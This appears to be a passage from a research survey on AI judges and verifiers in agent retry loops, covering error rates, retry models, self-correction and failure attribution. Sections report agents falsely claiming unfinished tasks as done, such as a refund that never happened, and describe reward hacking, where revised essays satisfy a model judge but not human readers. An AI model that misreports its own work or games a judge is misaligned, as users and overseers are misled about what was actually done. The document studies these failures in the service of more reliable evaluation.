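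In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity and leniency for 14 model configurations on about 1,300 web and desktop attempts. The next table gives the calculated precision, at two success rates, of the most and least lenient of these configurations and of two judges that Rosset and colleagues tested on 106 web attempts. The WebVoyager judge is an older design that reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer.

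| Judge | s | ℓ | Precision if 50% succeed | Precision if 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 0.96 | 0.66 | 59% | 14% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.60 | 59% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 80% | 30% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 90% | 49% |

The judge with the highest sensitivity ties for the lowest precision, because it passes two-thirds of the failed attempts. For a weak agent, low leniency matters much more than high sensitivity. If a tenth of attempts succeed, reaching 90% precision requires sensitivity to be 81 times leniency (s/ℓ = 81), so even a judge that recognised every success could pass only about one in 80 failed attempts.

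Fail verdicts, by contrast, become less reliable as an agent improves. With s = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.2, 99% of fail verdicts are correct when a tenth of attempts succeed, but only 47% are correct when nine-tenths do. At that higher success rate, fail verdicts, which trigger reflection, are less reliable than pass verdicts.

### Accuracy in 2026

The phone benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges, made by pairing six judging methods with five models, on 931 attempts that people had labelled. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Slightly over half of the attempts had succeeded, so a judge that gave every attempt the same verdict would have scored at most 53%. Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots and a short set of guidelines was the most accurate judge and also one of the simplest. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences, so some of the judges' errors are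 probably on attempts that people also find unclear.

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Among attempts that at least four of five methods judged wrongly, 30 of 48 were false fails when GPT-5-mini was the model, often because the judge relied on the last frame. When Qwen2.5-VL was the model, 71 of 78 were false passes. The Qwen judges accepted partly finished tasks and overlooked conditions, such as a requirement that a car park be the nearest one. A developer can also shift the balance between false passes and false fails by combining verdicts from several methods. Passing an attempt when at least three of six methods voted for it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% sensitivity, while requiring five votes gave 95.1% and 67.4%.

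Judges can rank agents well even when they make many errors on single attempts. If s and ℓ are the same for every agent, an agent with a true success rate p receives a judged rate of

ℓ + (s − ℓ)·p

If a judge passes 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, agents that succeed 40% and 50% of the time appear to succeed 48% and 55% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, but the better agent still ranks higher. Wang and colleagues computed judged success rates for 24 pairings of an agent with a benchmark. The best judge's ranking of the pairings had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. But the same judge was wrong about one attempt in eleven, which matters for an agent that writes a lesson after each attempt, because it depends on the individual verdicts.

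Across the 30 judges, balanced accuracy (the average of s and 1 − ℓ) was a good predictor of how well a judge ranked the agents. Precision did not help predict this. A strict judge can get high precision by passing only the obvious successes, but its rankings then depend on how obvious each agent's successes look.

The assumption that s and ℓ stay the same often fails. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) applied fixed judges to successive versions of coding agents on 250 real software issues and compared the verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. The judges were more likely to pass failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same issues. Andrade and colleagues also found their judges more lenient towards stronger agents, presumably because such agents fail in less obvious ways. Some of the effect in the coding study could also come from tests that reject good patches,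 and no one has yet reviewed the patches independently to rule this out.

This undermines a standard correction. Someone who has measured s and ℓ on labelled attempts can recover the true success rate from the judged rate q:

p = (q − ℓ) / (s − ℓ)

For the 40% agent above, this gives (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.4, the true rate. Now suppose a new version truly succeeds half the time, but its failures are more convincing, so ℓ rises to 0.3. The judged rate is 60%. Correcting it with the old ℓ gives 57%, a gain of 17 points instead of the true 10. The uncorrected verdicts would have shown a gain of 12. In Li's coding data, reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase comes from noise in the measured rates, which the division also magnifies.

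Some recent judges have very low leniency. On 140 web attempts, the Universal Verifier passed only 1% of those that people had failed. Rosset and colleagues had used these attempts while developing it, so its 8% leniency on 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators is a fairer figure. It also failed nearly a third of the real successes in each set. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5.2 in the older WebVoyager judge cut leniency on the 140 attempts from 45% to 10%, but also lowered sensitivity from 76% to 56%.

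*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports the best figures for a judge of whole attempts. Three annotators, who did not know the judge's scores, reviewed 480 attempts it had accepted and 480 it had rejected, across 16 applications. They found that 475 of the accepted attempts were full successes and the other five were partly successful. Of the rejected attempts, 25 (5.2%) were full successes. The judge's sensitivity, meaning the share of real successes it accepts, also depends on what fraction of all attempts it accepts. If it accepts only a fifth, for instance, these figures imply that it misses about 17% of the real successes.

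Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *OSWorld-Pro* that judging individual steps is harder, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as judges. They divided 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each dependent on the ones before it, and collected over 67,000 human labels. For every step, the judge had to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing and decide whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each possible answer equal weight. The human column shows how closely two people agreed when they labelled the same steps independently.

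| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge is close to human level at recognising finished work but well below it at telling whether a step helped, which is again the credit assignment problem. Each later question counts only if the judge answered the earlier ones correctly, so the progress score probably overstates how well it judges steps.

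More reasoning improved most of the judge's scores but not its feasibility score. The human annotators marked 15.3% of cases infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% with the maximum. With more reasoning, it more often judged impossible subgoals to be reachable. The judge cost about 80 cents per task at its most expensive setting, whereas annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

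### Confident reports of unfinished work

Several of the false passes that Lù and colleagues describe began with an agent's mistaken account of its own work. One agent was asked for the product in the second row and second column. It opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. A third was asked to buy a box of cereal but left it in the shopping cart, and the judge described the cereal as bought.

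*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this kind of failure in simulated customer service. In a typical case, the agent tells a traveller that the reservation has changed and a $686 refund is on its way, but the database has no record of either. The agent made such false reports in 45% of failed attempts at airline tasks and 48% at retail tasks. The share was only 3% in technical support for phones, where the simulated customer could check the result, but one set of tasks is too little to show that checking was the reason.

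Five judge models then had to tell these false reports from real successes. Advani measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a random false report more suspicious than a random success. Guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of model and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64. The same model scored 0.58 with the message included. Checklists, step-by-step instructions and the full task specification did not solve the problem. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs, trained on labelled examples, scored about 0.83. The test deliberately selects the most convincing failures, and stronger judge models now exist, so 0.64 is a poor guide to a current judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts. The result does show that a judge can see the whole conversation and still fail to check whether the action took place.

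Persuasive wording only partly explains why judges pass failed attempts. The judges tested by Andrade and colleagues saw screenshots and actions but none of the agents' own text, and they still passed between 22% and 66% of failed attempts. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts barely helped, because single verdicts could be wrong about as often as they were right. On failed attempts in VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with tasks that involve images, only 48% of single verdicts were correct. When the judge had to choose between success and failure, with no option for partial success, the share of failed attempts it passed on the same benchmark rose from 53% to 64%.

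Their remedy resembles the Universal Verifier's early list of criteria. The model first sees only the task and the opening screen and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the attempt against that description. This cut GPT-5's leniency from 22% to 13% and lowered its sensitivity by only one point.

A judge can be too strict almost as often as it is too lenient. In *iOSWorld* (2026), people graded 128 attempts at phone tasks by Claude Opus 4.6 against detailed criteria. Compared with those grades, a judge that read the whole trajectory was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. A second automated judge was too lenient on 188.

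### Judging robots from images

A judge of a robot's attempts has to work from camera images and may have no database to check afterwards. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models, which read both images and text, on 2,197 object-handling attempts drawn from 14 public sources. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5; the best of 13 detectors reached 0.77, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

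The models' scores varied widely between tasks. When success meant that an object had visibly moved, the models were nearly always right. When success depended on contact, they did little better than chance, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. A peg resting on the rim of a hole can look much like a properly seated one. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to predict success, so their mistakes were disproportionately false passes.

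In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of robot failure detectors to a shortage of recorded failures. They created more failures by altering successful attempts, and trained a detector that raised success rates when connected to a robot's control system. Such training does not always carry over to new settings, however. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general-purpose models they started from.

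The reference can be wrong here as well. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed attempts by OpenRUA, a system in which a coding agent writes programs for robots. In about a quarter of these attempts, the official check contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction had not mentioned. A judge that followed the instruction could pass such an attempt, and its verdict would be counted as a false pass.

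## What a wrong verdict does when the agent can retry

An agent that can retry stops when its result is judged a pass and tries again when it is judged a fail. A false pass therefore ends the loop on a wrong result, while a false fail makes the agent redo a task it had already completed, which uses up an attempt and may replace a good result with a bad one. Shinn and colleagues preferred false fails in their programming agent. They reasoned that when a correct program fails a faulty test, the agent may notice the fault and leave the program alone, whereas a false pass makes it submit too early. Pan and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on websites and found false fails more harmful.

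### A model of retrying

Suppose an agent makes up to K attempts at a task, each independent of the others and each successful with probability a. A judge with sensitivity s and leniency ℓ gives a verdict after every attempt. The agent returns the first attempt that passes, or its last attempt if none does. The probability that any one attempt passes is

c = a·s + (1 − a)·ℓ

A passed attempt is correct with probability a·s/c, the judge's precision. The judge fails all of the first K − 1 attempts with probability (1 − c)ᴷ⁻¹. The agent then returns its last attempt whatever the verdict, and this attempt is correct with probability a. Adding the two cases gives

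P(correct) = (a·s/c)·[1 − (1 − c)ᴷ⁻¹] + a·(1 − c)ᴷ⁻¹

The table applies the formula to an agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts and may make four.

| Judge | Final result correct | Some attempt passes | Average attempts | Correct with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 76% | 76% | 2.5 | 100% |
| s = 0.9, ℓ = 0.1 | 65% | 81% | 2.4 | 79% |
| s = 0.9, ℓ = 0.3 | 53% | 93% | 1.9 | 56% |
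| s = 0.7, ℓ = 0 | 65% | 61% | 2.9 | 100% |
| s = 1, ℓ = 0.3 | 55% | 94% | 1.8 | 59% |

Someone who saw only the verdicts would choose one of the lenient judges, because the agent seems to succeed more often and in fewer attempts under those judges.

The last two judges each make only one kind of mistake. The strict judge fails 30% of the successes, which lowers the agent's success rate by 11 points compared with a perfect judge. The lenient judge passes 30% of the failures, which lowers it by 21. With ten attempts instead of four, the success rate rises to 92% with the strict judge but only to 59% with the lenient one. Extra attempts make up for false fails, but a false pass stops the agent from retrying. With no limit on attempts, the success rate equals the judge's precision. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ceiling and an average of 1/c attempts.

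If the agent has only one retry, the formula reduces to a·[1 + (1 − a)(s − ℓ)], and the two error rates do equal harm. False passes do more harm only when the agent has more than one retry. If s = ℓ, the verdicts carry no information and the result stays at a, however many attempts the agent makes.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that an attempt must pass several checks. For the judge with s = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.3, requiring three passes cuts the share of accepted results that are wrong from 44% to 8%, but doubles the average number of attempts to 4.2. These figures assume that the checks err independently. But verdicts from one model often share a mistake, and Andrade and colleagues gained little from voting over repeated verdicts.

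Measured error rates can be put into the same formula. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier accepted 76 of 92 correct attempts at retail tasks and 54 of 137 invalid ones, so s is 0.83 and ℓ is 0.39. The agent was right on 40% of attempts. For four independent attempts, the formula predicts a success rate of 57% with this verifier and 87% with a perfect one. Unlimited attempts with this verifier would add less than two points.

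### Hard tasks, broken checkers and revisions

The model assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds 60% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate is still 30% per attempt. But four attempts with the s = 0.9, ℓ = 0.3 judge then lead to success on 40% of tasks instead of 53%. Feasible tasks tend to pass early and leave the loop, so later attempts are increasingly at impossible tasks, where every pass is false. False passes make up 44% of passes on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 72% on the third.

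Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem with each model, accepted the first to pass the original tests, and used a much larger set of tests to find the false passes. The share of false passes grew with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. Weaker models also produced more false passes. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy with any number of retries.

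False fails can also cluster. Stroebl and colleagues noted that tests might reject every correct solution to a problem but did not know whether this happened in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests the checking programs that language models write for agent tasks, shows that it does. Checkers that failed every attempt at their task, good or bad, produced 88% to 96% of each model's false fails. Retrying can't help against such a checker. If the strict judge with s = 0.7 failed every attempt on 30% of tasks and made no mistakes on the rest, ten attempts would give 77% instead of 92%.

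Reflection is meant to break the assumption that a stays fixed, because the next attempt is a revision written in response to the verdict. Let r be the probability that a revision repairs a failed attempt, and d the probability that it spoils a successful one. If the agent revises once after a fail and stops after a pass, its success rate becomes

a + (1 − a)(1 − ℓ)·r − a(1 − s)·d

The second term is the gain from failures that the judge detects and the agent corrects. The last term is the loss from successes that the judge marks as failures and the agent then turns into real failures. The formula reduces to the earlier one for revision with a gold answer when s = 1 and ℓ = 0, and to the one for revision without a gold answer when revision is compulsory (s = ℓ = 0).

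If retries are independent and the judge is better than chance, the result cannot fall below a. When the agent revises its previous attempt instead, the result can fall below a, but only if the judge fails a correct attempt, because a wrong attempt that the judge passes is left unchanged.

### Programs that have to pass the agent's own tests

Shinn and colleagues' programming agent wrote up to six unit tests for each problem. It submitted its program if all of them passed, and otherwise reflected and rewrote the program. The benchmark's own tests scored only the final submission, so the agent could not use them to decide when to stop.

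| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the agent's tests | Correct, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor result on MBPP in Python to false passes. Of the programs that passed the agent's tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. These figures are shares of passes (one minus precision), so they don't measure leniency, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. The table implies that about one in seven of the wrong HumanEval submissions had passed the agent's tests, compared with about half on MBPP. Even these shares overstate how lenient the tests are on a single attempt, because the agent rewrites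 wrong programs that fail the tests and keeps those that pass.

False passes can explain why the agent gained nothing on MBPP in Python, but not why it lost three points. When a wrong program passes on the first try, the agent submits the same program it would have submitted without the loop. On MBPP in Rust, the share of false passes was about the same, but accuracy rose by four points.

The last column suggests a better explanation, since 59% of the MBPP programs in Python that failed the agent's tests were in fact correct. Unless the three-point fall was chance, the loop must have rejected correct programs and spoiled some of them. Moderate error rates are enough to lower accuracy, because an agent that is right 80% of the time has four times as many successes to spoil as failures to repair. With a = 0.8, s = 0.8, ℓ = 0.5 and r = d = 0.5, all invented apart from a, repairs add 5 points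 and spoiled programs remove 8, so accuracy falls from 80% to 77%.

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on the 50 hardest Rust problems from HumanEval, using GPT-4.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it revised in every round and damaged some correct programs. With tests but no reflection, it learned that something was wrong, but its changes did not fix the error. The results suggest that the loop needs both a verdict and an explanation, but each eight-point difference is only four problems. Even if two versions differed on only four problems and one version solved all four, chance would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight.

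### Web tasks with a judge in place of the true check

Pan and colleagues put their judges into a Reflexion loop on WebArena. A GPT-4 agent completed 15.6% of the tasks at its first attempt. When the judge reported a failure, the agent reflected and retried, for up to three rounds. With a judge that used the open model Mixtral to reason from captions, the success rate rose to about 18%, a relative gain of 16%. With the GPT-4V judge, it rose to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%. The upper limit on improvement came from replacing the judge with WebArena's own check, which gives the agent the same advantage as the gold answer did on HotpotQA.

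The judges therefore gave the agent some of the benefit of retrying without anyone writing a check for each task, but the gain was only 4.5 points at best. The model of independent retries predicts 33% for a judge with s = 0.8 and ℓ = 0.2, values that would match the GPT-4V judge's measured accuracy of about 80%. The agent probably fell short of that prediction because it could not do many of the tasks it failed, however often it tried.

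In a preliminary study, Pan and colleagues found that false fails did more damage than false passes. When the judge marked a successful attempt as a failure, the agent retried and nearly always failed. A false pass only took away the agent's chance to retry.

The harm from each mistake depends on how the agent's remaining attempts would turn out. After a false pass, the agent loses the chance to succeed on those attempts. After a false fail, it is worse off only if they end in a wrong result. A single false pass therefore does more harm than a single false fail when retries usually succeed, and less when they usually fail. A web agent that fails five tasks in six is clearly a case where the false fail is worse, while a programming agent that can recognise a faulty test is closer to the opposite case. The total harm also depends on how often each mistake occurs. At a 15.6% success rate, a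 judge with the same error rate on successes and failures makes over five false passes for every false fail.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured how a model reacts to a false fail. The model was shown its own answers to chemistry problems and told they were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. It apparently treated the message as an instruction to change the answer, not as evidence. For this model, a false fail therefore does about four or five times as much harm as a false pass.

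### Revising with no outside signal

A model can also review its own answer without a test, tool or other model, which Huang and colleagues call intrinsic self-correction. Besides the HotpotQA questions, they tested it on arithmetic word problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's arithmetic score fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and the score of Llama-2, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none led to a higher score than the original answers had received.

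GPT-3.5 kept its arithmetic answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) similarly reports that models were weak at finding errors but could correct them when told where they were.

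Huang and colleagues also found that some published gains came from unfair comparisons. In one method, several copies of a model debate one another's answers. With nine answers per problem, debate scored 83.0% on arithmetic, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another study, the review request included instructions that the original question lacked. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the question, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

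Newer models are better at correcting their own answers on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that included logic puzzles, in which the model chooses true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. One round of review raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones.

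On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same Claude model corrected 20% of its wrong answers but made 38% of its right ones wrong, and its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Within that benchmark, the models gained more on types of question whose answers were easier to check. These results fit the earlier diagnosis, because a model that can check its work has a usable verdict even without outside help.

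However, a higher score doesn't always mean that the model detected its mistakes. On a set of very hard multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, although it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong answers. The score still rose because the model started with so few right answers to lose. Stav and colleagues also did not compare review with sampling several answers and taking a vote, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

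The strongest model tested gained less, partly because it had fewer errors to correct. Those errors may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turned the balance of repair and damage into a stopping rule. One more revision helps on average only if the probability that the current answer is correct is below

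r / (r + d)

Revising every answer repeatedly also moves the success rate towards this value if r and d stay the same. The value is about 34% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice reasoning questions, so its success rate, which began at 35.0%, hardly changed. Wu and colleagues measured values from 95% in a favourable setting to 29% in a deliberately difficult one, so no fixed number of revisions is safe in every setting.

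The experiments used small open models. In the favourable setting, forcing Qwen2.5-3B to revise its answer five times raised its score on arithmetic problems from 74.0% to 87.5%. In a stress test with mismatched prompts, five forced revisions lowered the score from 70.0% to 11.6%. Stopping when a majority of the judge's eight votes accepted the answer gave 69.0%. The rule based on r and d gave 72.2%, which is not reliably better than never revising.

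A strong judge did not prevent a loss of accuracy when revisions were compulsory, because the fixed schedule ignored its verdicts. With a judge for which s − ℓ was 0.805, five rounds still reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. The revisions themselves did the damage, so a good judge may still be useful for deciding when to stop.

If the verdicts are too poor to support a stopping rule, the agent can keep its old answer unless the new one is clearly better. Wu and colleagues required a new answer to receive at least five more of the eight votes than the old one. With Llama-3-8B, for which s − ℓ was only 0.03, this kept accuracy at 79.3%, close to the 80.3% without revision. Accuracy fell to 22.3% under the stopping rule that relied on estimated error rates. In easier settings, keeping the old answer unless the new one was clearly better gave 81.0%, less than the 87.5% from five compulsory revisions.

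### Higher scores without better work

When a model revises its work to satisfy a judge, the judge's score can rise without the work improving. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises a measure of success without achieving what it was meant to capture. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays. One language model acted as both author and judge under different prompts. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people then scored each version against the same criteria without seeing the conversation that produced it.

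With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revisions much higher than the readers did. In the last round, the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the readers' scores either stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few.

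A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so a general weakness in the model's marking can't explain the whole gap between the first judge's scores and the human scores. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that a shared conversation leads author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. If so, developers should have the judge read each attempt without the earlier conversation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, which inflated its scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose later on.

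In the pass-or-fail setting, part of this inflation occurs even if the judge stays the same, because each further attempt is another chance for a false pass. Revision can also change the judge's error rates. As the previous section showed, a judge passes a share ℓ + (s − ℓ)·p of attempts when a share p are correct. If s and ℓ stay fixed and s is larger than ℓ, the pass rate of successive revisions can rise only if a larger share of them are correct. A rising pass rate with falling quality therefore means s or ℓ has changed, most likely because the revisions have become the kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. In the stress test by Wu and colleagues, a revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one at some point on 55% of the problems, and a majority of the judge's votes accepted 24% of these damaging revisions.

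Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, treat this as a statistical problem. A generator that keeps searching for proposals a verifier will accept may accumulate false passes, even if the verifier looked accurate beforehand. Their method decides when to stop the search so that the expected share of false passes among the accepted proposals stays below a chosen limit. They tested it on synthetic problems and on a protein-design benchmark, where a more demanding check than the verifier could show whether a proposal was correct.

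## When the verdict is right but the lesson is wrong

Even when the verdict is correct, the reflection model can attribute a failure to the wrong step, draw too broad a rule from one case, or mistake bad luck for a bad decision.

### Blaming the wrong step

Failure attribution means finding the step that made an attempt fail. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In one of its examples, a team of agents has to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves a correct table at step 12. At step 16 another agent leaves *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, and at step 19 the team answers five instead of six. The mistake to correct is the omission at step 16, which a lesson about counting more carefully would not prevent.

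Later steps can be blamed for a failure because they inherit an earlier mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that they may even show stronger signs of failure than the step that caused it, so any method that scores each step separately can pick the wrong one.

The usual test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed attempts, each labelled with its decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short transcripts, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long transcripts, so the best model got just four more of them right than the worst.

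Deng and colleagues found that three other models were less accurate. After reading the whole transcript once, these models named the exact step in 15% to 18% of cases and came within three steps in 61% to 73%. Coming within three steps may be good enough for some lessons, but in the film example a judge that was off by three could blame the final answer instead of the misread table.

Their own method, DeFA, maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. This raised exact accuracy to between 49% and 53%, using about nine model calls per attempt. On attempts of 33 to 130 steps, accuracy was still only 17%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports a similar gap on long attempts with the older models GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A plain judge found the right step 2% to 4% of the time, while a structured analysis found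 it 28% to 31% of the time. Models do much better on a newer version of Who&When in which researchers planted the errors, perhaps because planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. With a single reading, the models found the exact step in 68% to 72% of its text attempts.

Models may also hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on small open models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a probe identified the right step in 48% of the short transcripts, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The probe was trained on labelled examples that the prompted model was not given, which could explain part of the gap. But the model's own accuracy rose to 30% when the researchers strengthened the link between the parts of the network that tracked the failing step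 and the parts that wrote the answer.

Better attribution seems to produce better lessons. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to Trace2Skill, a system that turns past attempts into reusable written instructions. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, agents using the resulting instructions scored 6 to 15 points higher than agents using the original system's instructions. DeFA also supplied a fuller analysis of each failure, so the gain can't be credited entirely to finding the right step. In the *BenchTrace* data described earlier, finding the right steps was not by itself associated with fewer repeated mistakes.

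A simpler safeguard is to ask for evidence. The lesson-writing prompt in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) requires the model to name the decision it blames and cite later events in the trajectory as evidence that this decision caused the failure. This makes an invented event easy to catch, but a wrong cause may still be hard to spot. In the pan example from the background section, a model could blame the washing and correctly cite the reply "Nothing happens", although the agent had gone wrong earlier by reaching for a pan that wasn't there. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) manually traced how agents turned failures into lessons and found that unsupported explanations could be stored as rules for action. Stronger models generally made fewer such errors.

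Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, use reflections to spread the final result over the steps. The agent reflects on each step, and a model rates how faithful and informative each reflection is. The value of step *t* is then

V_t = α_t·R + (1 − α_t)·γ·V_{t+1}

Here R is the final result, α_t is the rating, from 0 to 1, and γ is a discount below 1. The last step gets the value R. An earlier step with a well-supported reflection gets a value close to R, while one with a poor reflection gets mostly the next step's value, reduced by γ. The formula can therefore pick out the informative steps in a success. If a failure counts as R = 0, however, every step gets a value of 0 regardless of its reflection, so the formula cannot locate the mistake. The full system beat an agent without memory in all five domains tested, for example by 54% to 38% in software engineering, but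 this comparison does not isolate the formula's effect.

### Rules that are too broad

Even a correct diagnosis comes from a single case, which cannot show how widely the lesson applies. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. The stored advice was that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary in tasks that change the state of a substance. This would help an agent boil water but not freeze it, and the same group of tasks includes freezing.

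*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested new lessons on four kinds of case: the original task and its close neighbours, other tasks the lesson was meant for, tasks that only looked similar, and tasks the agent could already solve. Lessons often helped on the tasks they were meant for but could hurt performance on the look-alikes. Broad, vaguely worded lessons hurt performance on the look-alikes and the already solved tasks more than specific lessons did. Errors also built up as the agent stored more lessons, even when each lesson had improved performance on the task it came from. Retrying the original task is therefore a poor test of whether a lesson is safe to keep.

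A simple calculation shows how often a lesson has to reach the right tasks. Suppose it raises the success rate by *g* on tasks where it applies and lowers it by *h* on look-alikes. If a share *w* of the tasks on which the agent reads it are the right kind, the average effect is

w·g − (1 − w)·h

A lesson's average effect is positive only if w is greater than h / (g + h), where w is the share of its uses that fall on the right kind of task, g is the number of points it adds there, and h is the number it takes away elsewhere. For example, a lesson that raises the score by 10 points on the right kind of task and lowers it by 30 on others must be used on the right kind more than three-quarters of the time.

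Specific lessons can also do great harm when an agent applies them to the wrong task. In *STRATA* (2026), an agent without memory solved ScienceWorld tasks about finding living things, but an agent with a memory of concrete procedures scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. It had retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it word for word. The researchers then linked opposite procedures in memory so that the agent would see a warning with each one. The ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 89.8 with links placed by hand and to 96.7 with links created by a rule. Even a specific lesson evidently needs to include when it does not apply.

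### Bad luck treated as a bad decision

An agent can make the best available choice at every step and still fail by chance. A lesson that tells it to choose differently will then make it worse. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the tendency to judge a decision by its result. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language models pass this bias on to later attempts through the lessons they write.

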